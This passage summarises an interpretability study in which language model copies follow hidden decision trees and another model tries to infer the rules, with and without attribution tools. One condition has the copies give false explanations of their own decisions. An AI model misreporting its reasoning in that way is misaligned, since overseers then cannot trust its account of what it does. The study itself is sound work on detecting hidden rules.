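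*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a prediction test with feature attributions. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of those pieces. Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote down the rule it inferred from ten inputs and their decisions. A third model applied this rule to 90 other inputs, and the researchers counted the correct predictions.

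They repeated this with the output of one interpretability tool added to the ten examples. When the copies gave no explanation of their decisions, or a false one, gradient-based attributions raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. More elaborate tools, including circuit tracing, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients mostly reflected which pieces of information affected the decision, while the other tools' outputs mostly reflected which pieces were present and their values. When the copies could explain their rule truthfully in words, asking them worked at least as well as any tool.

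This is good evidence that attributions contain some information about a model's other decisions, beyond what the explained decisions reveal. But the gain was modest, even though the rules were simple and the new inputs were of the same kind as the ten examples. An engineer at the bank's new branch would face a harder problem.
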